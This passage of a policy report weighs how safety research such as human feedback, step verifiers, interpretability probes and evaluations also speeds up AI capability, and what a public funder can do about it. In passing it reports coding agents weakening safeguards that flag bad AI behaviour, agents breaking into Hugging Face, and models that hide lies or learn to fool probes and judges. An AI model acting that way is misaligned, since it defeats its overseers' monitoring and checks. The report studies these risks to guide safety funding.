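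These substitutes preserve the capability gain better than they preserve the safety argument. Lightman and colleagues considered step feedback safer because it rewarded reasoning that people endorsed. Math-Shepherd labels a step as good if it tends to lead to correct answers, without anyone judging the reasoning, so a misleading step that often works would pass. The method is still called process supervision, but its labels come from outcomes, which process supervision was supposed to stop relying on. This could happen without anyone rejecting the safety purpose, because cheaper labels were a sensible improvement for anyone who mainly wanted better mathematics.

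Researchers developed critic models, which explain in words what is wrong with a piece of work, alongside the verifiers. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing step verifiers usually failed on problems harder than those in two standard test sets, and did worse than critics. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) combines the two approaches in a verifier that writes a reason for its verdict on each step. This verifier was trained on verdicts from Google's Gemini 3 Pro instead of labels from humans.

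OpenAI was already using material of this sort to make models more capable in 2023. Before their main experiment, Lightman and colleagues improved their models' reasoning with extra training on mathematical text. The text included about 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of what they call "critiques grading data". This data may have come from OpenAI's earlier safety research on critiques, but they don't state its origin.

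The role of step verifiers in today's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, is harder to establish. OpenAI could plausibly have trained such models against a step verifier as the natural next step in its own work. It had the method, the labels and a strong commercial reason, but this is conjecture. Another possible origin is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program rather than a trained verifier checks the result, for example by comparing a final answer with the known one. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that this removed a weakness of learned judges, which a model can game and whose verdicts are hard to explain, and that step verifiers bring the weakness back.

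If reasoning models owe most of their ability to checks of this kind, their training derives mainly from final-answer feedback, which Lightman and colleagues considered less safe. That group's safety research would then deserve less of the blame for the capability gains of 2025 and 2026, and would also have had less influence on how the most capable models learn to reason.

### Automated alignment research

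AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, now do part of the work of AI research, and some researchers hope that agents will eventually do much of alignment research. That might let people oversee systems that improve too fast for human researchers to keep up with. But an agent that can write the code for an alignment experiment, watch it run and analyse the results can do the same for a capability experiment. Unlike the spillover from RLHF, which came from a particular finding, this spillover comes from the agent that does the research. An agency that paid for a better automated alignment researcher would therefore probably get a better automated capability researcher too.

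OpenAI published measurements of its own agents on 18 November 2026 in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated share of tasks that the agents completed without human help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the agents may not have improved that much.

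Success also depended on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI maintains that "humans are still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). But asked hypothetically, its median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the agents.

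Some of this effort goes to safety. OpenAI estimates that its researchers' contributions to safety and alignment, counted in working weeks, grew by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute rise of any research area it tracked. The company attributes the rise partly to new hires and to the aftermath of the July incident in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Working weeks measure effort, so they don't show whether agents speed up safety research as much as capability research. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules because he was worried about the overall pace, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

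*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capability research because its progress is harder to measure. A test score is usually enough to show a capability gain, but an alignment researcher who tries a hundred ways to make a model honest may end up with one that has learned to hide its lies and scores as well as an honest one. Agents trained on tasks with checkable results would probably also get better at capability research before safety research. Better oversight methods could help correct this imbalance, but a method for judging hard-to-check alignment research might also help companies train models for other hard-to-check work.

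Automation could help with oversight, since agents leave detailed records and can build tools for monitoring other AI systems. It could also free human researchers to spend more time on oversight, though Chan and colleagues note that these researchers might work on capability instead. The agents also need monitoring, as OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

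Chan and colleagues recommend that companies measure how far they have automated safety research compared with capability research. The easiest ways are to test agents on both kinds of task and to ask staff in each area how much faster they work with AI. A randomised experiment, in which researchers do some tasks with AI and others without it, would take more work. A public agency could require the same measurements from teams it funds to build automated alignment researchers. It would then learn which kind of research these systems speed up more, in time to change what it funds.

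## Interpretability findings used to build and train better models

Human feedback and step-by-step supervision reward a model for what it writes, while interpretability researchers study what happens inside it. Their findings can raise capability in two ways. Engineers can design new models around a mechanism the researchers have found, or use signals from inside a model to control what it learns in training. The first approach has the longer record, and its main example begins with a copying mechanism that researchers at Anthropic studied in 2022.

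### How an induction head works

Most language models are transformers, which read text as a series of tokens and use components called attention heads to bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They hoped that reverse-engineering models would help researchers fix current safety problems and anticipate new ones.

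Take their example, "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and treat each word as one token. The model has to predict the next word:

1. A head in an early layer adds to each word some information about the word before it. The word "sat" now carries a trace of "cat".
2. At the second "cat", an induction head in a later layer searches for a word that carries a trace of "cat", and finds "sat".
3. The induction head copies "sat" forward, which makes the model more likely to predict it.

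The same steps then lead from "sat" to "on" and through the rest of the sentence. They also work on random strings that never occurred in training, because the heads follow a general rule.

Olsson and colleagues thought that induction heads might be the main mechanism of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. It lets a user show a model two or three worked examples and have it do the next one the same way. During training, induction heads formed just as in-context learning suddenly improved. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but for large models the evidence was only correlational.

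Later work strengthened the case somewhat. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which three models had to continue artificial sequences with all their induction heads disabled. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

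### Architectures built to pass recall tests

An attention head compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State space models avoid this by reading the text in order and updating a summary of fixed size, but in 2022 they were clearly worse than transformers at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small tests to find out why. In the induction test, a model has to recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the text. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" and has to answer "2". They cited Olsson and colleagues' argument that these skills account for most in-context learning.

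Existing state space models did badly, and Fu and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't reliably store a token that follows a particular event or compare tokens from different parts of a text. They designed a layer, H3, to do both. H3 keeps recent tokens in a short memory, so when "2" arrives it can check whether "a" came just before. If so, it stores "2" and outputs it when "a" appears again.

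The last column of this table gives perplexity, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Model | Induction test | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
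| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

H3 performed almost as well as the transformer, and a hybrid of H3 with two ordinary attention layers outperformed the transformer, with a perplexity of 19.6 (lower is better). Larger hybrids generated text 2.4 times as fast as transformers. But the tests contributed little to the hybrid's advantage. When Fu and colleagues added two attention layers to Gated State Spaces, which had done very badly on the induction test, that hybrid reached a perplexity of 19.8.

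In *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), Poli, Massaroli and colleagues expanded the tests into a set of "mechanistic design" benchmarks, which they said were grounded in interpretability research, and used them to choose between designs. Their Hyena model scored 97.2% on associative recall over 131,000 tokens, compared with 0.6% for H3. A Hyena model with 355 million parameters also nearly matched a transformer of the same size on ordinary text (a perplexity of 9.2 against 9.1) with almost 20% less training computation.

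Later the same year, a team that included some of the same researchers found that the tests had been too easy. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models and found that transformers still beat the newer designs on real text. Weak recall explained 82% of the gap on average, and a 70-million-parameter transformer was better at recall than a Hyena model 20 times its size. The earlier tests used a tiny vocabulary and required only one recall per text, always in the same place. Real text often requires several recalls at unpredictable places, so Arora and colleagues wrote a harder test that does too.

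Engineers still use recall tests when designing models. *Mamba* (2023), which introduced a later state space model, used the induction test, and *Kaczmarz Linear Attention* (2026) used the harder test from Arora and colleagues. According to *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026), poor recall is still a major obstacle for models without attention, and has motivated both new designs and hybrids. Engineers have also kept building hybrids, and the *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) lists the H3 hybrid as the first in a line that later includes Jamba and Kimi Linear.

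It's harder to say how much of this depended on the research on induction heads. Arora and colleagues trace associative recall to 1969, so engineers would have had a version of the test anyway, but Olsson and colleagues gave them a better reason to think associative recall mattered for language.

### The 2023 debate on publishing

H3 worried some people in AI safety, who saw it as a capability advance inspired by safety research. In an online post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (2023) asked whether mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's computations, could advance capability faster than alignment.

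Hobbhahn and Chan thought interpretability research could advance capability in three ways: by directly producing a better model, by inspiring someone else's design, or by giving engineers tools that speed up their work. They knew of no case in which making a network more interpretable had also made it more capable. They had two examples of inspiration, both capability papers whose authors confirmed that the induction-heads work was a core motivation. Hobbhahn and Chan expected more spillover as the tools improved, because tools that reveal more about a model help people both align and improve it. They recommended showing the riskiest findings to a small trusted group first and publishing the rest widely.

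Many researchers replied that the gains so far were tiny. In *Interpretability externalities case study*, a forum discussion of H3, one participant said that no capability advance credited to interpretability had contributed to the best models or persisted as models grew. Arora and colleagues' figures support the view that the gains were small. At around 160 million parameters, switching from H3 to Hyena lowered perplexity by about half a point, while roughly tripling the size of a transformer lowered it by 1.6 points. GPT-3 was already nearly 500 times larger than the bigger of those two transformers. The claim that no advance persisted looks weaker now that hybrids have spread, although their spread may be due more to the mixture with attention than to H3 itself.

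The small gains reassured only some people. Another participant in the H3 discussion pointed out that interpretability had done just as little for alignment. One researcher whose opinion Hobbhahn and Chan collected, who signed as Lucius, thought the field had been harmless only because it was so bad at explaining models. He expected that understanding models well enough to detect deception would also bring large capability gains. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post compared this to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into knowledge for bombs and knowledge for reactors.

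Both sides argued from the fact that far more people work on capability than on alignment. Supporters of publishing said that a new finding therefore speeds up alignment proportionally more. Opponents replied that most readers will use the finding to make models more capable. Which effect is larger probably depends on what capability researchers could have done without the finding. If they already have many ways to improve a model, one more adds little, whereas a safety researcher with no way to detect deception would gain a lot from a first method. H3 fits the case for publishing quite well, since engineers had other ways to improve language models. A method that greatly reduced the cost of training would fit it less well.

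### Training with internal signals

Since 2025, researchers have tested several ways to use a model's internals to control what it learns or how it behaves. One is to choose the training data. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated how much each training text contributed to the formation of particular attention heads. They then retrained small models (14 to 160 million parameters) with the most influential texts repeated or left out. Repeating up to 10% of the texts made induction heads form sooner, and leaving them out delayed their formation. Repeating or leaving out random texts had no such effect. Many of the influential texts were highly repetitive, such as computer markup.

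In-context learning rose and fell along with the heads, which supported Olsson and colleagues' theory. Chen and colleagues also found a way to make this ability appear earlier in training. But the heads reached similar final scores whichever texts the researchers repeated or removed, so the experiment did not show that the finished model would be better.

Another way is to steer the model while it runs. Researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors for this, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Starting from a description of a trait such as flattery, software collects answers that show the trait and answers that don't, and averages the model's internal activity over each group. The difference between the averages is the persona vector:

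*v* = (average activity with the trait) − (average activity without it)

To change the model's behaviour, an engineer adds α × *v* to its activity, where α is a number that sets the strength and direction of the change. Suppose one internal measurement averages 5 in flattering answers and 2 in the others. The value of *v* for that measurement is 5 − 2 = 3, so setting α to −1 subtracts 3 and makes flattery less likely. Engineers can also use *v* to detect when a model is becoming more flattering. Less flattery makes a model more trustworthy and perhaps a better product, but it doesn't let the model do any new task, so there is little capability spillover.

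Internal signals can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used this method to make a model invent fewer facts. They trained probes, small networks that use a model's internal activity to estimate things such as the chance that a claim is false. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, first labelled the claims in answers from the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma, and the probes learned to predict those labels. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma could keep, withdraw or correct it. Other probes scored the result, and the scores served as the reward in Gemma's training.

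Made-up claims fell by 58%. Of this, 10 points came from Gemma making fewer false claims after training and 13 from it withdrawing or correcting claims. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer while Gemma was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Training was responsible for only part of the gain, since made-up claims also fell by roughly 31% when the untrained model had the same monitoring and inserted corrections.

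The savings were larger, as computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for having Gemini check everything. The probes were also more accurate than Gemma's own grades. When the researchers generated 256 attempts at each correction and used the probes to choose one, the choice was right nearly 15 percentage points more often than when they used Gemma's grades. Gemma's internal activity evidently contained information about accuracy that its written grades didn't.

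On ten standard tests, including mathematics and science, the trained model scored about the same as before. The largest change was a two-point drop on a test of general knowledge, so the experiment produced almost no general capability gain. The method could still improve capability elsewhere, because it makes it easy to produce rewards for tasks that no simple program can check. Prasad and colleagues want to try it next on flattery, and on making a model's code and reasoning shorter without loss of performance, which would mainly save money.

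### The record since 2025

The design route has produced a larger gain since H3, but it is doubtful how much of that gain came from safety research. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention, and when nothing in the text is relevant, much of it goes to the first token, which researchers then call an attention sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) added a gate that can turn a head's output down, and the sinks disappeared in models of up to 15 billion parameters. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and that the score on a test with texts of 128,000 tokens rose from 31.7 to 58.8. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* counts the study of attention sinks as interpretability that led to fundamental improvements, but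 concedes that such analysis may be informal and ad hoc. Much of it is ordinary engineering that companies would do even if they had no interest in safety.

The training route has changed more. In 2023 its effect on capability was mostly a prediction, and now there are working methods with measured savings. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion and at the same time announced a plan to control what models learn in training. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire promises better alignment, but also models that learn from less data and a "dramatically better return to scale". Its example is a text that solves mathematics problems in the style of a pirate. Ordinary training teaches a model both the mathematics and the style, and Goodfire wants to keep only the mathematics. The same control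 could stop a model from learning to deceive, or help it learn mathematics faster.

Documented cases of spillover have increased since 2025, but they are still weak evidence of large general gains. The training experiments used small or medium-sized models, and the most impressive of them left general test scores roughly unchanged. AI companies could be getting more from these methods in private, but the published results show no effect comparable to that of human feedback.

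Training on internal signals also carries a safety risk, because a model trained against a probe may learn to fool it, making the probe useless for catching bad behaviour. Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the model, so that Gemma couldn't earn rewards by changing its internal activity. The probes still worked on the trained model, but the researchers accept that more training might stop them working. Goodfire suggests training with one set of interpretability techniques and testing with another.

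Goodfire also sees an advantage in having a measure of progress in interpretability, which researchers have struggled to agree on. It proposes judging the tools by whether they make training produce the desired results. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, had warned in 2023 against a field that gave the most status to work that made models better. He judged research by how much it taught him about models. A public agency could move from Nanda's standard to Goodfire's while funding the same people to build the same probes, because a more accurate probe scores better on both.

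## Evaluations that become training targets

Goodfire had to train probes before it could reward a model for accuracy. An evaluation is easier to turn into a reward because it already consists of tasks and a way to score them. Engineers can also use the score as a target without training on the tasks. To learn how much harm a model could do, evaluators look for prompts and tools that bring out its best performance, which product designers also want.

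### A risk test that became a standard measure

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI tied the test to its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for judging how dangerous a model is. One risk the framework covered was that a model might act on its own, and OpenAI considered the ability to do software engineering unaided a key component of that risk.

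The model gets a program's code and a user's report of a fault, and has to edit the code to fix it. Hidden tests then check the result. Some fail on the original code and should pass once the fault is gone. The rest pass from the start and are run again to confirm that the model hasn't broken anything else. The tests run automatically, so scoring needs no human judge.

The tasks came from an earlier test, SWE-bench, whose scores understated models' abilities because many of its tasks were unfair. In one, a solution could pass the hidden test only if its warning message used an exact wording that the bug report never mentioned. OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 tasks, threw out 68.3% of them and released 500 of the others. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original test and 33.2% on the new one. The low scores mattered for safety because a company that underrates its model may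 skip precautions.

Companies soon began to report the score whenever they released a leading model. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting its own. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also recite details of some tasks or of the human programmers' fixes, which researchers call contamination. This probably happened because companies train on public code, not because anyone set out to cheat.

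OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, instead. Scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew its recommendation.

SWE-bench Verified clearly became a target, but how much it sped up progress is much less clear. Companies already had strong commercial reasons to build coding agents, and contamination explains part of the rise in scores. A trusted common score helps engineers see which of two changes works better, so the benchmark probably sped up progress somewhat, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

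### The dispute over FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that can take experts hours or days. OpenAI had paid for the work. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch AI would keep to itself. Many people, including some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems, had assumed that no AI company could see them. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December.

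In an online discussion, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu apologised for the secrecy and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Critics replied that this promise did not address the main danger. A company with its own copy of a test can run it on many small models and on unfinished versions of a large one, keep the changes that raise the score and drop the others. This improves its models without training them on the problems. An outside evaluator who scored only finished models would give the company far less feedback on which changes help.

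One participant thought that the value of informing the world probably outweighed the harm from acceleration, but that the concealment had been a mistake. Another asked why OpenAI would need these problems when it had so many others to train on, and was told that very hard, well-made tests are much scarcer than training data.

The critics were right about how a company could use such a test, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI used FrontierMath that way, and its staff denied that the problems had guided the development of o3. OpenAI could also have bought a similar set of problems elsewhere. One participant estimated the cost of the whole set at between $400,000 and $2 million, a small sum for a leading AI company. The clearer harm was to Epoch AI's reputation as an independent evaluator, which OpenAI couldn't have bought from a contractor.

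### Training directly on scored tasks

For reinforcement learning, companies put a model into an environment, a simulated workplace with files, tools, a task and a program that scores the result. One common method has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt with the group's average. If two of four attempts pass, the average is 0.5, so training makes the two successes more likely and the two failures less likely. If all four pass or all four fail, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing. For a model that passes a task with probability *p*, the chance of a mixed group of four is:

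1 − *p*⁴ − (1 − *p*)⁴

That comes to 88% when the model passes half the time, but only 19% when it passes one time in 20 or 19 times in 20. So a pass-or-fail test of a dangerous ability becomes good training material only when models begin to acquire the ability, which is also when evaluators most need the test to be reliable.

Turning a public test into training data takes little work. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a public set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. *Harbor RL*, a guide for customers of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains how to download the tasks and train a model on them, with the test results as the reward. The same files can also be used for evaluation. The guide is direct evidence that people can train on a public test suite, but not that any leading company trained a released model that way.

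Large developers have also combined their tools for training and testing models. According to *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the company Prime Intellect used environments in one format to generate data, train its model and evaluate it. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes a similar practice at DeepSeek, where AI agents build new environments and an internal platform checks and exports them for both training and evaluation. A survey, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), lists MLE-Bench, which tests agents on 75 machine learning competitions, alongside MLE-Dojo, which turns similar competitions into an environment where agents can experiment and refine their solutions.

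The skills used to build evaluations also carry over to training. In April 2025 three people left Epoch AI to found Mechanize. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) promised "virtual work environments, benchmarks, and training data" that would allow the full automation of the economy. Besiroglu, who had apologised over FrontierMath, had co-founded Epoch AI in 2022, according to *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025). Mechanize sells its environments to leading AI companies. In these environments, a model might have to add a feature to a program or find a bug, and its grade becomes the reward in training.

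Mechanize doesn't mention Epoch AI's tests in either of its descriptions of itself, and its founders were open about wanting automation as soon as possible. They took their expertise with them. Writing a realistic task, with a scoring program that a model can't exploit, takes the same skill whether the customer wants to measure a model or improve it. A public evaluator that trains people in this skill is also training them for companies that can pay more.

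### Drawing out a model's best performance

An evaluator who gives a model a clumsy prompt and no tools may conclude that it is harmless when a criminal with better tools could use it to do harm. Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model is capable of. Much of this work goes into the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and organises its steps.

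OpenAI noted in 2024 that the same GPT-4 model solved 2.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the original test, with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. OpenAI took this as a reason to keep testing models after training, because outsiders might make them more dangerous. But a scaffold that fixes ten times as many faults is also a better product for programmers, and anyone can use it without training a new model. Outside developers built these scaffolds to compete on a public leaderboard, so the test itself prompted the improvement.

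### AISI's Inspect

AISI released its evaluation software, Inspect, in May 2024. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, now has more than 200 ready-made tests of coding, reasoning and other abilities. AISI has since published more of its methods and infrastructure so that other evaluators don't have to start from scratch. The evaluators Apollo Research and METR build on Inspect. So do AI companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*.

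Developers use Inspect when building models, but mostly to measure them. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* explains how to score a model with Inspect in an environment of the kind used for reinforcement learning. The documentation for *inspect-evals 0.22.0* directs users to a package that runs Terminal-Bench 2.0 inside Inspect, and Thinking Machines Lab's training guide uses the same tasks. However, AISI didn't write Terminal-Bench, and there is no published evidence that any company has trained on tests AISI wrote. Good measuring software probably still speeds up development a little, because engineers don't have to build their own. Apollo Research found features in Inspect that would have taken it months to build.

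The organisation Arcadia Impact maintains Inspect Evals under contract to AISI. Jay, the head of technology and standards for Inspect Evals, suggests asking before publishing any test whether it would be acceptable for AI companies to train on it. The answer may be no for advanced mathematics, but evaluators might want companies to train on tests of moral reasoning under uncertainty. A funder may also want companies to use its tasks, as ARIA did when it offered them tasks in software verification. The question suits a public agency because staff can answer it separately for each test and write the answer down before they know how popular the test will be.

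### The case for testing anyway

Without tests, neither companies nor governments would know when to take precautions. OpenAI says in its *Preparedness Framework* that it will not release a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, but it can't apply that rule without a way to tell whether a model has reached the threshold. Governments also rely on tests by outside researchers. The funder Open Philanthropy notes that the British and American institutes used several, including the hacking test Cybench, to examine Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. It also warns that capability evaluations "are not on track for the role they are expected to play". Guthmann (2026) argues in *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* that countries would need such tests to verify an international treaty on AI, but doubts that a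 test score alone would create much political pressure.

Paul Christiano made a fuller case for sharing such information in 2023 in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He argued that people who build AI already know its abilities well, so published results mostly inform everyone else, including those who decide on precautions. He also argued that some of the acceleration is later offset, because developers use up easy improvements sooner. If better information speeds up AI by a day now, he guessed, about half a day is regained later, when safety work will be more valuable. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration.

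Part of that argument is weaker now. Christiano thought progress came mainly from larger and more efficient models and depended little on detailed knowledge of what models could and couldn't do. Companies now train models on scored tasks, so a good test can contribute much more directly to the next model.

On the other hand, companies now have many other sources of tasks, so one more public set of ordinary programming tasks makes little difference. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million, with money from insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, to build environments that train and test agents (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Plato raised $16 million to build simulated jobs for agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). The argument is weaker for tasks that need rare or secret expertise, such as those an agency might write with government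 specialists in hacking or biological weapons. Companies would find these harder to buy, and training on them would do the most harm.

### Private tests and delayed release

Some precautions barely inconvenience outsiders. OpenAI recommends password-protecting test files and adding canary strings, unique markers that let developers find the files and remove them from training data. These measures prevent accidental training on the test, but they don't stop a company that wants to train on it.

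Keeping the tasks private gives more protection. FrontierMath's held-out solutions also let Epoch AI look for signs of memorised answers. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares problems whose solutions OpenAI had with problems that Epoch AI had held back:

| Problem set | GPT-5.4 Pro's score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score on held-back problems |
|---|---|---|
| Main set (290 problems) | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
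| Hardest set (48 problems) | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. The small number of held-back problems limits what the comparison can detect. If the two groups of problems in the main set were equally hard, chance would still produce gaps of up to about 15 points in 19 comparisons out of 20.

Holding back some problems also doesn't prevent the use that worried FrontierMath's critics. A company can still use the problems it sees to choose a design that really is better at mathematics, and its scores will then rise on the held-back problems too. To prevent this, the evaluator has to keep the whole test private and limit how often a company can run it.

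Keeping a test private makes its errors harder for outsiders to find. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, only 12 FrontierMath problems are public. In June 2026, after people had been citing the scores for a year and a half, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 more, together 42% of the total. Public tests had serious errors too, but anyone can read SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, so OpenAI could audit it even though another organisation had written it. FrontierMath's secrecy is also uneven, because Epoch AI needs OpenAI's permission to share the problems OpenAI commissioned. A public agency could avoid this by owning the tests it pays for.

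An evaluator can also delay publishing its tasks until the best models pass nearly all of them. Those models would then learn little from the tasks, though weaker models still could. But outsiders couldn't check a judgment that a model is safe to release until long after the company had released it. Withholding details of the testing creates a similar problem. When ARC Evals, the group now called METR, described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, it left out the transcripts and the details of the agents it had built. That kept its elicitation work from those competing to build better agents, but readers couldn't judge whether the group had tried hard enough to find dangerous abilities. Christiano, who had helped to set up the group, thought it should eventually publish considerably more.

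## How to judge whether a result favours safety or capability

Human feedback, step verifiers and coding tests all advanced both safety and capability. An agency that funds such work has to judge which the work advanced more, or it can't tell whether it is keeping its focus on safety.

### Differential progress

Differential progress, or advancing safety faster than capability, goes back to a 2002 argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He thought that bans on commercially valuable technologies would probably fail, but that people could still influence the order in which technologies arrive. He argued that they should try to slow down the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies, so that vaccines, for example, come before engineered viruses.

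Nielsen (2024) points out in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that the idea is harder to apply than it sounds. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that has one may be more willing to strike first. Bostrom's own list of technologies worth hurrying included superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), partly because it could help defend against nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would agree today, and wonders how much such labels depend on which danger people are discussing.

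Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, apply the idea to single AI projects. A researcher can raise a model's score on a safety measure with or without raising its general capability. They think this spillover can help or harm safety. The textbook page *Safety and General Capabilities* gives the example of a more capable language model, which is better at avoiding harmful answers but may also be better at deceiving people.

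Models get more capable every year, and some safety scores rise with capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask safety researchers to improve safety more than would have happened by default. Ideally, safety researchers would avoid advancing general capabilities at all, since many other people already do that work and safety researchers can use the results.

A funder can sometimes reduce capability spillover by asking for something narrower. Hendrycks and Mazeika split truthfulness into accuracy (being right), calibration (being as confident as the evidence warrants) and honesty (reporting what the model internally represents as true). Accuracy is a capability, so a call for calibration and honesty would lead to less spillover than a call for "truthful AI", which would attract work on all three.

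### Soares's arithmetic

Researchers often defend a project that also advances capability by saying that it helps alignment more. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, argued in 2022 that this usually isn't enough, because some research can't be hurried.

In Soares's hypothetical example, it takes 1,000 person-years of research to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of what people can. Researchers can do 900 of those in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 fall into four chunks of 25 years. Each step within a chunk depends on the one before, so hiring more people wouldn't speed it up.

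If AGI is 26 years away, the four 25-year chunks can run side by side and finish with a year to spare. Now suppose a project completes all 900 person-years of parallel work but brings AGI two years closer. It has done 90% of the work and used up only 8% of the time, but AGI now arrives after 24 years, a year before the four chunks can finish.

Soares thinks the most important alignment work has to be done in sequence. Fields such as mathematics and physics have often had to wait for a new generation to replace the old one's concepts, and alignment may need several rounds of this.

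The example depends heavily on the date of AGI. Losing two years matters only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. If it was coming sooner, the serial work would have failed anyway, and if it was coming later, the serial work still succeeds. Suppose nobody knows the date and every moment in the next 50 years is equally likely. The serial work then has a 50% chance of finishing in time without the project and a 46% chance with it. Let *q* be the chance that the parallel work would get done without the project. If that chance doesn't depend on the date, the chance of finishing everything is:

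- without the project: 0.50 × *q*
- with the project: 0.46

The project is worth having whenever *q* is below 0.92. So when the date is uncertain, Soares's own model can favour the project, unless other people were very likely to do the parallel work anyway. Soares holds that parallel labour isn't the bottleneck, which amounts to saying *q* is close to 1. An agency can at least investigate whether that is true of a particular project by asking who else would pay for it.

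Soares is more favourable to theoretical work, even if it might also advance capability, provided the researchers don't publish anything likely to bring AGI much closer. Such work at least makes progress on the serial part.

### The case for accepting some spillover

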